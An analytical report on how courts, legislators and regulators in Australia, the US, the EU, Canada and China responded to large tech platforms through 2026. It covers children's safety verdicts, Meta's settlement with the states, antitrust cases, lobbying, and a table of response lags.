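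Many children never had to evade an age check. AdNews' *Most under 16s remain online, despite social media ban* (2026) describes a survey by the data company Pureprofile in which only 31% of children had ever faced an age check by face scan, and close to half of those said they had passed as over 16. Face scans therefore stopped at most about one child in six. Other children moved to services the law does not cover, such as Discord and YouTube Kids.

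In March the regulator began investigating Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube, and it was still doing so in late July. A company that systematically fails to comply can be fined up to 49.5 million Australian dollars (about $35 million). The government plans to double that maximum, though even the higher sum would be small for Meta or Google. Reddit has challenged the law in Australia's top court, arguing that it limits political expression. The government's lawyer told the court in November that the limit was modest and justified.

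None of these figures measures whether children are happier or sleep better. An age limit should help a child most when the child's friends leave the services too, and this can hardly happen while four in five still use them. The limit may work better for children who are now ten or eleven, because a company only has to keep them from joining, whereas a 15-year-old in 2025 already had friends and photographs there to lose.

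Other governments moved to set their own limits before the results were known. Malaysia's cabinet approved a minimum age of 16 in November 2025, the same month that most parties in Denmark's parliament agreed on 15, with exceptions for parental consent. France's National Assembly voted for 15 in January 2026, and Spain's prime minister promised 16 in February. Indonesia began restricting under-16s' accounts on services it considers high-risk in March. Brazil's milder rule requires children under 16 to link their accounts to a parent's.

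### Why Congress stalled while states acted

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022, four months after Haugen testified. Its central provision, a "duty of care", would require platforms to take reasonable design measures to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and compulsive use. The Senate passed it 91 to 3 in July 2024, but House Republican leaders never put it to a vote.

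Their objection resembled the American complaint about the EU's Digital Services Act. A company that must prevent eating disorders may find it safest to hide every post about them, including those that help people recover. Civil liberties groups made the same argument, and some LGBT groups feared that conservative officials would use the duty against material for gay and transgender teenagers. The sponsors narrowed the bill to meet these concerns. The companies also lobbied against it.

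In June 2026 the House passed its own children's safety package by 267 votes to 117. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* that the package left out the duty of care, which senators consider essential. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved Blumenthal and Blackburn's bill, but the two chambers still had to settle their differences, according to Hagen (2026) in *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*. Nearly everyone in Congress now favored a law on children's safety, and the remaining disagreement was over the duty of care, the provision that would restrain the companies most.

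The states acted without this agreement. Utah required parental consent for minors' accounts in 2023, New York restricted personalized feeds for minors in 2024, and Virginia set a default limit of one hour a day for under-16s in 2025. The industry challenged many such laws in court. State attorneys general could also sue under existing laws against deceiving consumers.

### Suing over design

Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online services from liability for users' posts, had defeated most earlier suits. Lawyers for injured children therefore stopped suing over posts and argued that the apps were defective products. A federal appeals court had shown in 2021 that this could work, when it let parents whose sons had died in a car crash at more than 100 miles an hour sue Snap over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Section 230 did not block the suit because the parents'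 claim was about a tool Snap had built and did not depend on what anyone had posted.

Lawyers then applied the same reasoning to infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and beauty filters. The argument is weaker here than with the speed filter. Infinite scroll would hold nobody's attention if the posts were dull, so some of the harm depends on what other people wrote or filmed. But the company chooses to make the feed endless, and would do so whatever the posts contained. Higher courts have yet to settle how to distinguish design from publishing.

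### The March 2026 verdicts

On March 24, 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking New Mexico's consumer protection laws. State investigators had worked undercover to document how adults approached children on Facebook and Instagram. The jurors found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its services were. The state did not have to prove that social media causes depression.

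The Los Angeles jury, which gave its verdict the next day, had to consider that kind of harm. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known as Kaley, had used YouTube from the age of six and Instagram well before its minimum age of 13. She said the apps had worsened her depression and distorted how she saw her body. Huamani and Ortutay (2026) explain in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* that, because of Section 230, jurors had to ignore the content she had watched.

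Kaley's lawyers relied heavily on Meta's own documents. One contained advice to attract children as "tweens", before they turned 13, to "win big with teens". Another showed that 11-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). The companies answered that Kaley's medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. YouTube added that she had averaged about a minute a day on its short videos.

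The jurors found, by ten votes to two, that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of a danger they knew about. They awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million as punishment, with Meta to pay 70%. Kaley only had to show that the apps were a "substantial factor", not that they were the only or main cause, so the jury could find for her even though the average effects in research are small. The effect on a child who was on social media all day from the age of six could be very different from the average, which also makes one verdict poor evidence about children in general.

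The trial was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate the value of about 2,000 similar suits. In June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies had said they would appeal. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, said in ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026) that appeals courts might reduce the March verdicts or overturn them.

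A judge, Bryan Biedscheid, heard the second phase of New Mexico's case and compared Meta's platforms to factories and the harm to children to pollution. In August he ordered Meta to pay another $567 million. KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports that the money will go to a teenage mental health fund. He also limited minors in the state to 90 hours a month, or three hours a day, on Meta's platforms, and ordered warnings and hidden "like" counts. But he did not restrict infinite scroll, autoplay or recommendations because Meta's rivals use them too, according to ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). The order set no deadline, and Meta said it would appeal.

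### The settlement with the states

The largest case began in October 2023, when California and 32 other states sued Meta in federal court (Los Angeles Times, *California sues Facebook parent Meta over alleged harm to young people*, 2023). The states accused Meta of misleading the public about features that hook children and of illegally collecting data on children under 13. Before the trial, Meta calculated that the states' demands could reach $1.4 trillion and put its own estimate at $4 million. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the first sum "unreasonable" and the second "not even a slap on the hand" (Law360, *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL*).

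Meta settled on August 26, 2026, in the trial's second week. The American Enterprise Institute's *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026) estimates that the company may pay about $18 billion over ten years, including a separate Texas agreement. The average annual payment would be less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Part of Massachusetts's share resolves the state's claims over Cambridge Analytica, eight years after that scandal broke.

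The changes to the apps may matter more than the money. California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists them. Users under 18 get these defaults, and only a parent can lift the first two:

- a limit of two hours a day
- a block on use from midnight to 6 a.m.
- no notifications at night or during school hours

Meta must also hide "like" counts from minors, ban cosmetic-surgery filters for them and offer them a feed without personalized recommendations. An independent auditor will report on compliance.

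Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, said in NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* that the states would have struggled to get some of these changes through legislation. They might also have struggled to win them in court, because Gonzalez Rogers ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred families' injury claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks.

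The two-hour limit will not affect most users. American teenagers averaged a little under an hour a day on Instagram in a 2023 Gallup survey. The limit will mainly affect the heaviest users, for whom the evidence of harm is strongest, if Meta can tell how old they are. Infinite scroll remains, and the feed without personalized recommendations is off unless teenagers turn it on.

A teenager who reaches the daily limit on Instagram can open TikTok, so Meta insisted that about 30% of the settlement money depend on its rivals. The states will receive that part only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections and together pay the same amount, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). If other platforms agree to similar terms, Meta's daily limit will drop to one hour. The condition protects Meta from losing teenagers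 to competitors but also gives state officials a reason to pursue those competitors.

Florida refused to join the settlement, and its attorney general called the payments "peanuts". Thousands of suits by families and school districts continue. In the autumn TikTok, YouTube, Meta and Snap settled on confidential terms with two teenagers whose cases were due for another test trial in Los Angeles (Bansal 2026, *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?*). Such settlements compensate the plaintiffs, but they keep internal documents out of open court and give appeals courts nothing to rule on.

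### The comparison with tobacco

Lawyers and journalists often compare these cases with the suits that led to the 1998 tobacco settlement, in which the largest cigarette companies promised 46 states about $206 billion over 25 years and accepted limits on advertising. The legal strategies were similar. In both industries, internal documents damaged companies that had publicly played down the risks, and state attorneys general achieved what Congress had not. The social media plaintiffs won sooner, however. Smokers began suing in the 1950s and collected almost nothing for four decades, while Kaley won the first case of her kind to reach a jury.

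The scientific comparison is much weaker. Smokers are 15 to 30 times as likely to get lung cancer as nonsmokers, and nobody has found an effect of social media close to that size. Cigarettes also carry no speech, so tobacco companies had no equivalent of Section 230.

The tobacco settlement also reduced smoking by raising cigarette prices, and Meta's settlement cannot reduce Instagram use in the same way. Cigarette companies passed the cost on to smokers, raising wholesale prices by 45 cents a pack almost at once. The share of American high school students who smoked fell from 36% in 1997 to 22% in 2003, partly because of higher prices. Instagram is free, so a payment by Meta gives teenagers no reason to use it less. Any effect must come from the new defaults and the auditor.

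States spent only a few percent of their tobacco money on preventing smoking. Much of California's share of the Meta settlement is meant for young people's mental health, but the legislature and governor will decide how to spend it.

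## 2021 to 2026: resistance from the companies and the US government

Meta's settlement with the states in August 2026 was a rare concession. Over the previous five years, the large platforms had fought most new rules by lobbying, withdrawing services or going to court. From 2025 they also had the US government's help against foreign regulators.

### Lobbying in Brussels and Washington

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023) put the technology industry's annual spending on EU lobbying at €97 million in 2021 and €113 million in 2023. By October 2025 it had reached €151 million, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. Meta spent the most, at €10 million.

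In Washington, Issue One's *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* counted $71 million in federal lobbying by eight companies in 2025, not including Amazon and Apple. Meta spent the most there too, a record $26.3 million, and had 89 lobbyists, about one for every six members of Congress. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) found that 11 companies and trade groups spent $41.8 million in the first half of 2026, 10% more than a year earlier. Some of the growth came from AI companies that had recently begun to lobby.

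These sums are small for the companies, since Meta takes in $26 million in a little over an hour. They are also poor evidence of influence, because the EU passed the DMA and the DSA even though the industry spent record amounts while they were being debated.

LobbyControl's *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) describes a campaign that may have achieved more. In September 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter asking European regulators to make it easier to train AI on Europeans' data. The letter's supporters claimed to speak for European businesses, but at least a third of them worked for Meta, received money from it or had a close partnership with it. A year later the European Commission proposed a rule of the kind they had requested. But the Commission might have proposed it without Meta's campaign, because Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had criticized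 the EU's data protection rules in a report less than two weeks before the letter appeared.

### Blocking the news in Australia and Canada

In February 2021 Australia's parliament was about to pass a law requiring Facebook and Google to pay publishers for news. If a platform and a publisher could not agree on a price, an arbitrator would choose between their final offers. Facebook responded by blocking news in Australia (Smith, Wagner and Whitley, 2021, *Facebook blocks news in Australia rather than pay publishers*). It also took down pages run by health departments and emergency services, but said this was a mistake.

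Facebook restored the news eight days after the block began, according to Mediaweek's *Facebook reinstates news content to Australian feeds* (2021). By then the government had amended the bill. DW's *Facebook to restore Australia news pages* reports that the amendments made arbitration a last resort and required the government to warn a platform before applying the law to it. Google and Facebook then signed deals with publishers reportedly worth about 200 million Australian dollars a year, and the government never applied the law to either company. The payments depended on the platforms' willingness to continue, and in 2024 Meta said it would not renew its deals.

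Canada passed a similar law, the Online News Act, in June 2023. Meta removed news from Facebook and Instagram there that August, and the block was still in place in November 2026, according to MobileSyrup's *Meta says news 'very likely' to return to its platforms in Canada* (2026). A year after the block began, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, estimated that the country's news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on the two services. Google, by contrast, agreed to pay 100 million Canadian dollars a year.

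The companies probably chose differently because news matters more to a search engine than to a social network. People who search for a wildfire or an election expect to find news, while Facebook users still have their friends' posts and videos without it. Meta also had a reasonable objection to the law. Publishers post their own links on Facebook because the links bring them readers, and it is odd to make a company pay for sending them those readers. The block did not break the law, which applied only to platforms that carried news.

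The block has worn down the Canadian government. Geist (2026), a law professor and longtime critic of the act, argues in *From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants* that Canada's 2026 budget largely abandoned the attempt to make platforms pay for news and culture. Taxpayers will instead provide about 1.5 billion Canadian dollars in new or renewed support. Marc Miller, the culture minister, said that the news law and a companion law on streaming "haven't worked in the time frame we hoped they would" (MediaPolicy.ca, *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act*, 2026). Meta expects trade talks between Canada and the United States to settle the matter (Heer, *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, 2026). Miller would not discuss any talks with the company.

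### Suing before a law takes effect

NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Meta, Google and Amazon, works mainly through lawsuits and spent only $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. In 2022 California passed the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required online services that children are likely to use to assess risks to children and give them strong privacy settings by default. Companies were to comply from July 2024. NetChoice sued in December 2022, and a federal judge blocked the law in September 2023. An appeals court lifted part of that order in August 2024, but the judge blocked the whole law again in March 2025.

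The judge thought the law probably violated the First Amendment, so the challenge was more than obstruction. But a company that wins a temporary order gains time even if it later loses the case.

The EU's procedure gives companies less opportunity to delay. Challenging a Commission decision does not suspend it unless a court orders the suspension. X is contesting its fine under the DSA but still had to submit a plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

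### The companies' turn toward Trump

Republicans had accused the platforms of bias for years, and Trump resented Facebook and Twitter for suspending his accounts after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. In a book published before the 2024 election, he warned that Mark Zuckerberg would "spend the rest of his life in prison" if he acted illegally to influence the vote. Elon Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024 and spent more than $250 million to help elect him and other Republicans. Other large technology companies moved closer to Trump mainly after he won. Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft each gave $1 million to his inauguration fund, and Zuckerberg, Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Sundar Pichai of Google sat near him at the ceremony.

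On January 7, 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the United States and let users write corrective notes instead, as X did. It loosened its rules on what people could say about immigration and gender, and restricted its automatic filters mostly to serious offenses such as terrorism, child abuse and fraud. Zuckerberg also accused foreign governments of censoring American companies and promised to work with Trump against them. A reporter asked Trump whether Zuckerberg was responding to threats Trump had made, and Trump answered, "Probably." Later that month Meta agreed to pay $25 million to settle Trump's lawsuit over the suspension of his accounts.

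Meta had other reasons for the change. Joel Kaplan, its head of global policy, said that one or two of every ten posts the company removed may not have broken its rules. Meta later reported that mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half, while bullying and violent material had become slightly more common. These figures, which come from Meta itself, suggest a real trade-off between wrongly removing posts and leaving up harmful ones, but given the timing, politics probably also played a part.

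The companies had good reason to fear the new administration, which had inherited the big antitrust cases, but they could also hope for its help abroad. According to LobbyControl, Kaplan said at the Munich Security Conference in February 2025 that Meta would ask for Trump's help whenever it felt that European regulators were discriminating against it.

### Washington's pressure on other governments

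That month Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries that imposed digital taxes or unfair rules on American companies. The White House named the DMA and the DSA among the rules it would examine. In August 2025 Trump told foreign governments to "show respect to America and our amazing tech companies or consider the consequences". Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats in Europe to campaign against the DSA.

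Canada gave way first. It had planned to collect a 3% tax on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on June 30, 2025. On June 27 Trump broke off trade talks over the tax, and on June 29 Canada dropped it.

The EU, a much larger market, was harder to sway. It reached a trade deal with Trump that summer without agreeing to change either law. In November Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, offered a deal on steel and aluminum tariffs if the EU reconsidered its digital rules. The Commission has since set up a "dialogue" with the administration, which LobbyControl fears will give the US a say in how the EU enforces those rules.

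On December 23, 2025, less than three weeks after the Commission fined X, the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. One was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who had written to Musk about his interview with Trump. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg, who run HateAid, a German group that helps victims of online abuse. Rubio accused them of trying to coerce American platforms into suppressing opinions. Ahmed was a permanent US resident, and a judge temporarily blocked the government from detaining him.

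Breton's letter was open to criticism, but the other four had no power to fine anyone or give orders. They had published research, advised advertisers or helped people report posts. Punishing them for this is hard to reconcile with a campaign for free speech, and it may deter other researchers who need to travel to the United States.

On September 24, 2026, the United States asked the EU's General Court for permission to support X and Musk in their case against the €120 million fine. In *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026), the US Department of Justice objects to the Commission holding Musk personally liable along with X and basing the fine on the revenue of all the businesses he controls. It argues that this approach ignores the legal separation between a company and its owner and affects American companies that have nothing to do with X.

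The objection matters because the DSA's maximum fine is 6% of a company's worldwide revenue. If X had revenue of $3 billion and Musk's other companies had $20 billion, the maximum would be $180 million for X alone, or $1.38 billion if the Commission could include the others. EU competition law has long treated companies under common control as one business, so the Commission's method is not new, though applying it to an individual owner is unusual. The department's broader complaint, that the Commission has no authority over companies outside its territory, is weaker because X offers its service to people in Europe.

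In *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026), Cook and Chan quote the Commission's reply that making laws to protect its citizens is the EU's "sovereign right". They also note that in July the Justice Department had intervened on behalf of another Musk company in a lawsuit over gas turbines at an AI data center in Mississippi.

### The Digital Omnibus

The European Commission was meanwhile proposing to loosen some of its own rules. In November 2025 it published the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act. The Commission expected it to save businesses €5 billion by 2029, according to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*. The main proposals on privacy were these:

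- Data would no longer count as personal for a company that had no reasonable means of identifying the person behind it.
- Companies could rely on "legitimate interest", rather than consent, to train AI on personal data, with some safeguards and a right to object.
- Websites would have to let people refuse cookies with one click and could not ask them again for six months. Browsers could eventually send each user's choice automatically.
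- Companies would have to report a data breach to regulators only if it posed a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours instead of 72.

The first of these would have changed the most. Suppose an advertising firm knows that "user 48213" reads about diabetes and lives near Lyon, but only the website that supplied the data can connect the number to a name. If the firm could not reasonably learn the name, the GDPR might no longer cover what it does with the data, even though the firm could still show that person ads for diabetes treatments. The Commission said it was only writing recent court rulings into the law. Privacy groups replied that it went further than the courts had.

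On October 21, 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed on its own version of the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this version keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data but still makes AI training easier. Members of the European Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. The Council and the Parliament must agree on a common text before the law changes.

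Helen McEntee, the Irish minister who spoke for the Council, said its version would "simplify and streamline the EU's digital rulebook" while keeping high standards of privacy (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, The Brussels Times, 2026). There is a good case for simplifying the rules. The GDPR seems to have burdened small companies more than large ones, and cookie banners annoy people without protecting them much. Letting users refuse cookies with a single click would make the law work better for them.

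Others see the package as a retreat under pressure. LobbyControl reports that 114 of the 138 participants in five Commission workshops on the package were companies and only nine were civil society organizations. It also finds that the proposals closely follow the industry's requests. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, writes that even the Council's version weakens data protection in favor of AI training.

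Both descriptions are accurate for different parts of the package. The cookie rules are mostly simplification. The rule on AI training is a real concession, and it probably helps Meta and Google more than small companies because the two hold so much more personal data. But Sweden's main business federation, Svenskt Näringsliv, complains in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council is backing away from simplifying the GDPR. Meta had already told the Irish government that the Commission's original proposal fell "significantly short".

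### Whether the companies captured the response

LobbyControl believes corporate interests are capturing parts of EU decision-making. In the United States, the campaign group Tech Oversight says the Trump administration has dropped or settled major investigations into the large technology companies that supported the president.

The TikTok case is the best American evidence for capture. In 2024 Congress passed a law that banned the app unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Trump delayed enforcement for a year through a series of orders, until investors he favored took over the American business. Issue One also reports that the White House spared Zuckerberg and Pichai from testifying at a Senate hearing on child safety in July 2026.

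The antitrust cases, however, suggest that the companies had not captured the US government. Trump's administration asked courts to break up Google's advertising business, appealed for tougher remedies in the search case and appealed its loss against Meta. Axios (2025) reported that Meta spent $8 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2025, more than any other large technology company, yet the FTC's case against it went to trial. Meta could have settled cheaply if it had captured the agency, but the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC wanted at least $18 billion, while Zuckerberg offered $450 million before the trial and later about $1 billion.

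One explanation is that the administration wants power over the companies for itself and objects when foreign governments use their own power over them. Many Republicans still distrust the platforms, and a pending lawsuit gives a president some leverage over a company. The White House also does not control the states, and Republican attorneys general helped lead the case that cost Meta about $18 billion.

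The Commission also kept issuing fines. It fined Google €2.95 billion days after Trump had threatened new tariffs over digital rules, and it fined X that December. It has been tougher on Chinese companies under the DSA, fining both Temu and AliExpress more than X. The difference could reflect fear of Washington, but it could also reflect the violations themselves, since unsafe toys are more serious than a misleading checkmark.

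The clearest sign of American influence is the timing of a fine against Google. According to LobbyControl, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen postponed a €1 billion fine in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. The Commission fined Google €890 million that July, which AFP's *EU fines Google €890 million, risking U.S. fury* (2026) said could worsen tensions with Washington. If the reports are right, American pressure delayed the fine by about four months and may have reduced it slightly, but did not prevent it.

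## How long each response took

Most responses to the platforms took years, much longer than four months. A response lag is the time between two stated points, such as a first warning and a binding rule, so a figure is hard to interpret without knowing both. The table subtracts calendar months and ignores the day, so a figure can be off by up to a month. For example, the government sued Google over search on October 20, 2020, and the judge found the company liable on August 5, 2024 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Final Judgment*, 2025). That is 46 calendar months, but about 45.5 counting the days.

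| Response | Clock starts | Clock stops | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Cambridge Analytica story, March 2018 | Governor signs, June 2018 | 3 |
| Australia's age limit | Haidt's book, March 2024 | Law takes effect, December 2025 | 21 |
| Google ad technology, US | Suit, January 2023 | Remedies decision, September 2026 | 44 |
| Google search, US | Suit, October 2020 | Liability ruling, August 2024 | 46 |
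| Digital Markets Act | Proposal, December 2020 | First fines, April 2025 | 52 |
| Google search, US | Suit, October 2020 | Remedies opinion, September 2025 | 59 |
| Meta's purchases, US | Suit, December 2020 | Ruling for Meta, November 2025 | 59 |
| Meta's settlement with the states | Haugen's documents, September 2021 | Settlement, August 2026 | 59 |
| Digital Services Act | Proposal, December 2020 | First fine, December 2025 | 60 |
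| GDPR | Proposal, January 2012 | Rules apply, May 2018 | 76 |
| Google Shopping, EU | Inquiry opens, November 2010 | Last appeal fails, September 2024 | 166 |

The table measures the responses to different end points, so it can't be used to rank them. California appears 17 times as fast as the Digital Markets Act (DMA) because the table counts the months until California's law was signed, but until fines were imposed under the DMA. California's attorney general announced the first penalty under the state's law in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora agreed to pay $1.2 million. That was 53 months after the scandal, one month more than the DMA took from proposal to fines. The GDPR took 84 months from its proposal to the first large fine on a platform, which France imposed on Google in January 2019 over how it obtained consent on new Android phones.

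### Where the clock starts

The 59 months from the Google search suit to the remedies opinion measure the court's speed but leave out the years when officials could have sued and did not. The FTC began its own Google inquiry in mid-2011, 171 months before the opinion. That inquiry dealt mostly with other conduct, but Politico reported in 2021 that the agency's investigators had also found evidence of Google's deals for placement on phones. In 2005, Google first agreed to share revenue with Apple for the default position in Safari, and counting from that agreement would make the lag about 20 years. But Google still had strong rivals then, so the contract probably did little harm at first. A fair starting point lies somewhere between 2005 and 2011.

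The date at which to stop counting is also debatable. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two judges found Google had broken the law but neither took away its competitive weapons. Vaheesan works for the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases. People who think only a breakup would count as a response would say it hasn't happened yet.

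The choice of starting date matters just as much for Instagram. Facebook agreed to buy the app in April 2012, the Associated Press (2012) reported, and that August the FTC voted 5–0 to close its investigation without acting. The agency then waited until 104 months after the deal to sue. The ruling for Meta came 59 months after the suit, or 163 months after the deal.

Counting from the purchase assumes that the purchase was harmful, which the FTC failed to prove. But the delay affected what the FTC could prove, because the judge assessed the market as it was in 2025. *FTC v. Meta Platforms* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Dechert, calls that choice pivotal.

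### Unfinished cases and failed bills

Of the five large monopoly cases that federal agencies brought against platforms between 2020 and 2024, two have produced remedies, after 44 and 59 months. The average is about 52 months, but it leaves out the cases against Amazon and Apple, which have lasted 39 and 33 months without a trial. Statisticians call these two figures censored because they are only minimums, and leaving them out makes the average too low if the slowest cases are the ones still open.

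Amazon's case will probably raise the average time from suit to remedies decision. If the trial starts in March 2027 as scheduled, that will be 42 months after the suit. The two Google cases each took 24 months from the first day of trial to the remedies decision. At that pace, Amazon's case would take 66 months in total, and the average of the three would be 56 months.

Even the Google search case is unfinished. The Department of Justice filed a brief in the appeal on October 21, 2026, and the appeals court could still change both the verdict and the remedies. By December 2026 the case had lasted 74 months.

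Laws pose a similar problem, because a list of enacted laws includes only the attempts that succeeded. California passed a privacy law three months after the Cambridge Analytica story. Congress has not passed a general privacy law in the 105 months since that story, so it does not appear on such a list. The Kids Online Safety Act has been before Congress in various versions for 58 months. The two antitrust bills that died in 2022 have no lag to measure because they never became law. A comparison of societies therefore needs to include the share of attempts that succeeded as well as how long the successes took.

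### Which part took longest

The delay has five parts: noticing a harm, building a coalition, legislating, litigating and securing compliance. These parts overlap, and nobody records when a society notices a harm, so the length of the first two can only be estimated.

The GDPR took 51 months from proposal to adoption, according to the dates in Digital Policy Alert's *Commission issues proposal for General Data Protection Regulation outlining data transfer requirements*. The European Parliament voted on its version after 26 months, and the member states' governments agreed on theirs after 41. Getting Facebook to ask for consent to personalized advertising took longer, at 66 months from the day the rules took effect. In the United States, legislating on privacy has taken longer than any other part of the response, and it is still not finished.

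Litigation was the longest part of the Google Shopping case. The Commission took 79 months to investigate and impose its fine, and Google's appeals took another 87. The DMA was meant to avoid such delays. Legislators finished it in 21 months, but the first fines came 31 months after that. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* says that the law's enforcement was supposed to be "fast and furious" and that the cases against Apple and Meta took 13 months. Most of the remaining time went to designating the gatekeepers and giving them time to prepare.

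The Digital Services Act took 22 months to legislate, and another 38 months passed before a fine. The case against X took up 24 of those 38 months, since the Commission opened it on December 18, 2023 (Bellissens, 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). For both laws, securing compliance took longer than legislating.

In American antitrust, the longest completed stage came before anyone sued. The Justice Department filed its search case against Google 93 months after the FTC closed its inquiry. Some officials had noticed a problem by 2013, so what was missing was mostly a coalition willing to act on it. Compliance could also take a long time. Under the final judgment in the search case, the plaintiffs must first settle the privacy safeguards for users' search data, and Google then has up to six months to build the system for sharing it.

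A company usually keeps its gains while the case against it is pending. The Justice Department's October brief puts Google's payments for default placement at more than $26 billion a year, and Google could keep its exclusive contracts throughout the first trial. In an earlier brief, quoted by MLex (2026), the government warned that "a competitive window may close" if Google can keep using its monopoly profits this way.

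On children's safety, the states sued Meta 25 months after the first stories based on Haugen's documents, and the company settled 34 months later. Litigation was therefore the longest stage that can be dated. There is no good estimate of how long people took to notice the harm, because researchers still disagree about how large it is.

### China's crackdown

China moved much faster once its leaders decided to act. In November 2020 regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, two days before trading was due to begin. The company was Ant, a payments and lending business affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba. Its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulators in a speech ten days before they stopped the listing. Officials then drafted and completed antitrust rules for the whole internet industry in three months, according to TechCentral. They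 opened an inquiry into Alibaba in December and fined it $2.8 billion about four months later, in April 2021. In July they ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing app Didi, less than a week after the company's shares began trading in New York.

In *Agility Over Stability* (2022), the legal scholar Angela Zhang attributes both the speed of China's response and its sudden changes of course to a system in which a few top leaders hold power but lack information. Regulators wait for a signal from them, and companies rarely resist once it comes. Alibaba accepted its fine without appealing. Courts in China answer to the Communist Party, so an appeal would have offered little protection, and the press could not freely question the policy. But the safeguards varied. Alibaba's regulator applied an existing competition law and published its reasoning, while Ant's listing collapsed almost overnight.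 When officials fined Didi $1.2 billion in 2022, they kept the national-security part of their findings secret.

The four-month figure also depends on the starting date. Alibaba was fined for making merchants sell only on its sites, a practice its rival JD.com had complained about to regulators in November 2015. The fine came 65 months after that complaint, longer than the American search case took to reach remedies. This fits a 2021 draft of Zhang's article, which describes enforcement swinging between very lax and very harsh.

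The speed did not last. DigiChina (2023) recounts that officials began to reassure the industry in 2022, and that by early 2023 Didi could register new users and a senior bank regulator had called some of the work "basically complete". In *A timeline of China's 32-month Big Tech crackdown*, the journalist Lilian Zhang dates the end of the campaign to July 2023, when Ant received a fine of nearly $1 billion. But officials ruled out a return to the situation before 2020, as ICTworks notes, so some of the rules outlasted the campaign.

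### The law that forced a sale of TikTok

Congress can also act quickly. On March 5, 2024, members introduced a bill to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it, and President Joe Biden signed a version of the bill seven weeks later, on April 24. A House committee had approved the bill 50 to 0 even though TikTok users, at the company's urging, flooded members' offices with calls. House leaders later attached the bill to a package of aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which made it hard to vote down.

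David Dagan of the Niskanen Center observes that Congress acted for national security reasons rather than social ones. Members feared that the Chinese government could use the app to collect Americans' data or influence what they saw. The target was foreign, and its American competitors stood to gain from a ban, whereas a general privacy law would have restrained them too.

The US law on TikTok had the safeguards that were missing in China. Both chambers voted in public, ByteDance had 270 days to sell TikTok, and two courts heard its free-speech objections before the deadline. The Supreme Court upheld the law only a week after hearing arguments, although the government had kept part of its evidence classified.

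The process slowed when the law was due to take effect. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, only if a sale was already well under way. Trump's orders delayed enforcement until investors completed the purchase in January 2026, with ByteDance keeping just under 20% of the new company. That was 21 months after Biden signed the law and 65 months after Trump first tried to force a sale by executive order, in August 2020. The courts had protected ByteDance's right to challenge the law, but nobody made the president enforce it after ByteDance lost.

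### The pacing problem

Scholars of technology policy call the tendency of law to fall behind technology the pacing problem. Gary Marchant and colleagues devoted a 2011 book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*. In an older version of the idea, David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change while its effects are still unknown. By the time people know the effects, so much depends on the technology that changing it is expensive.

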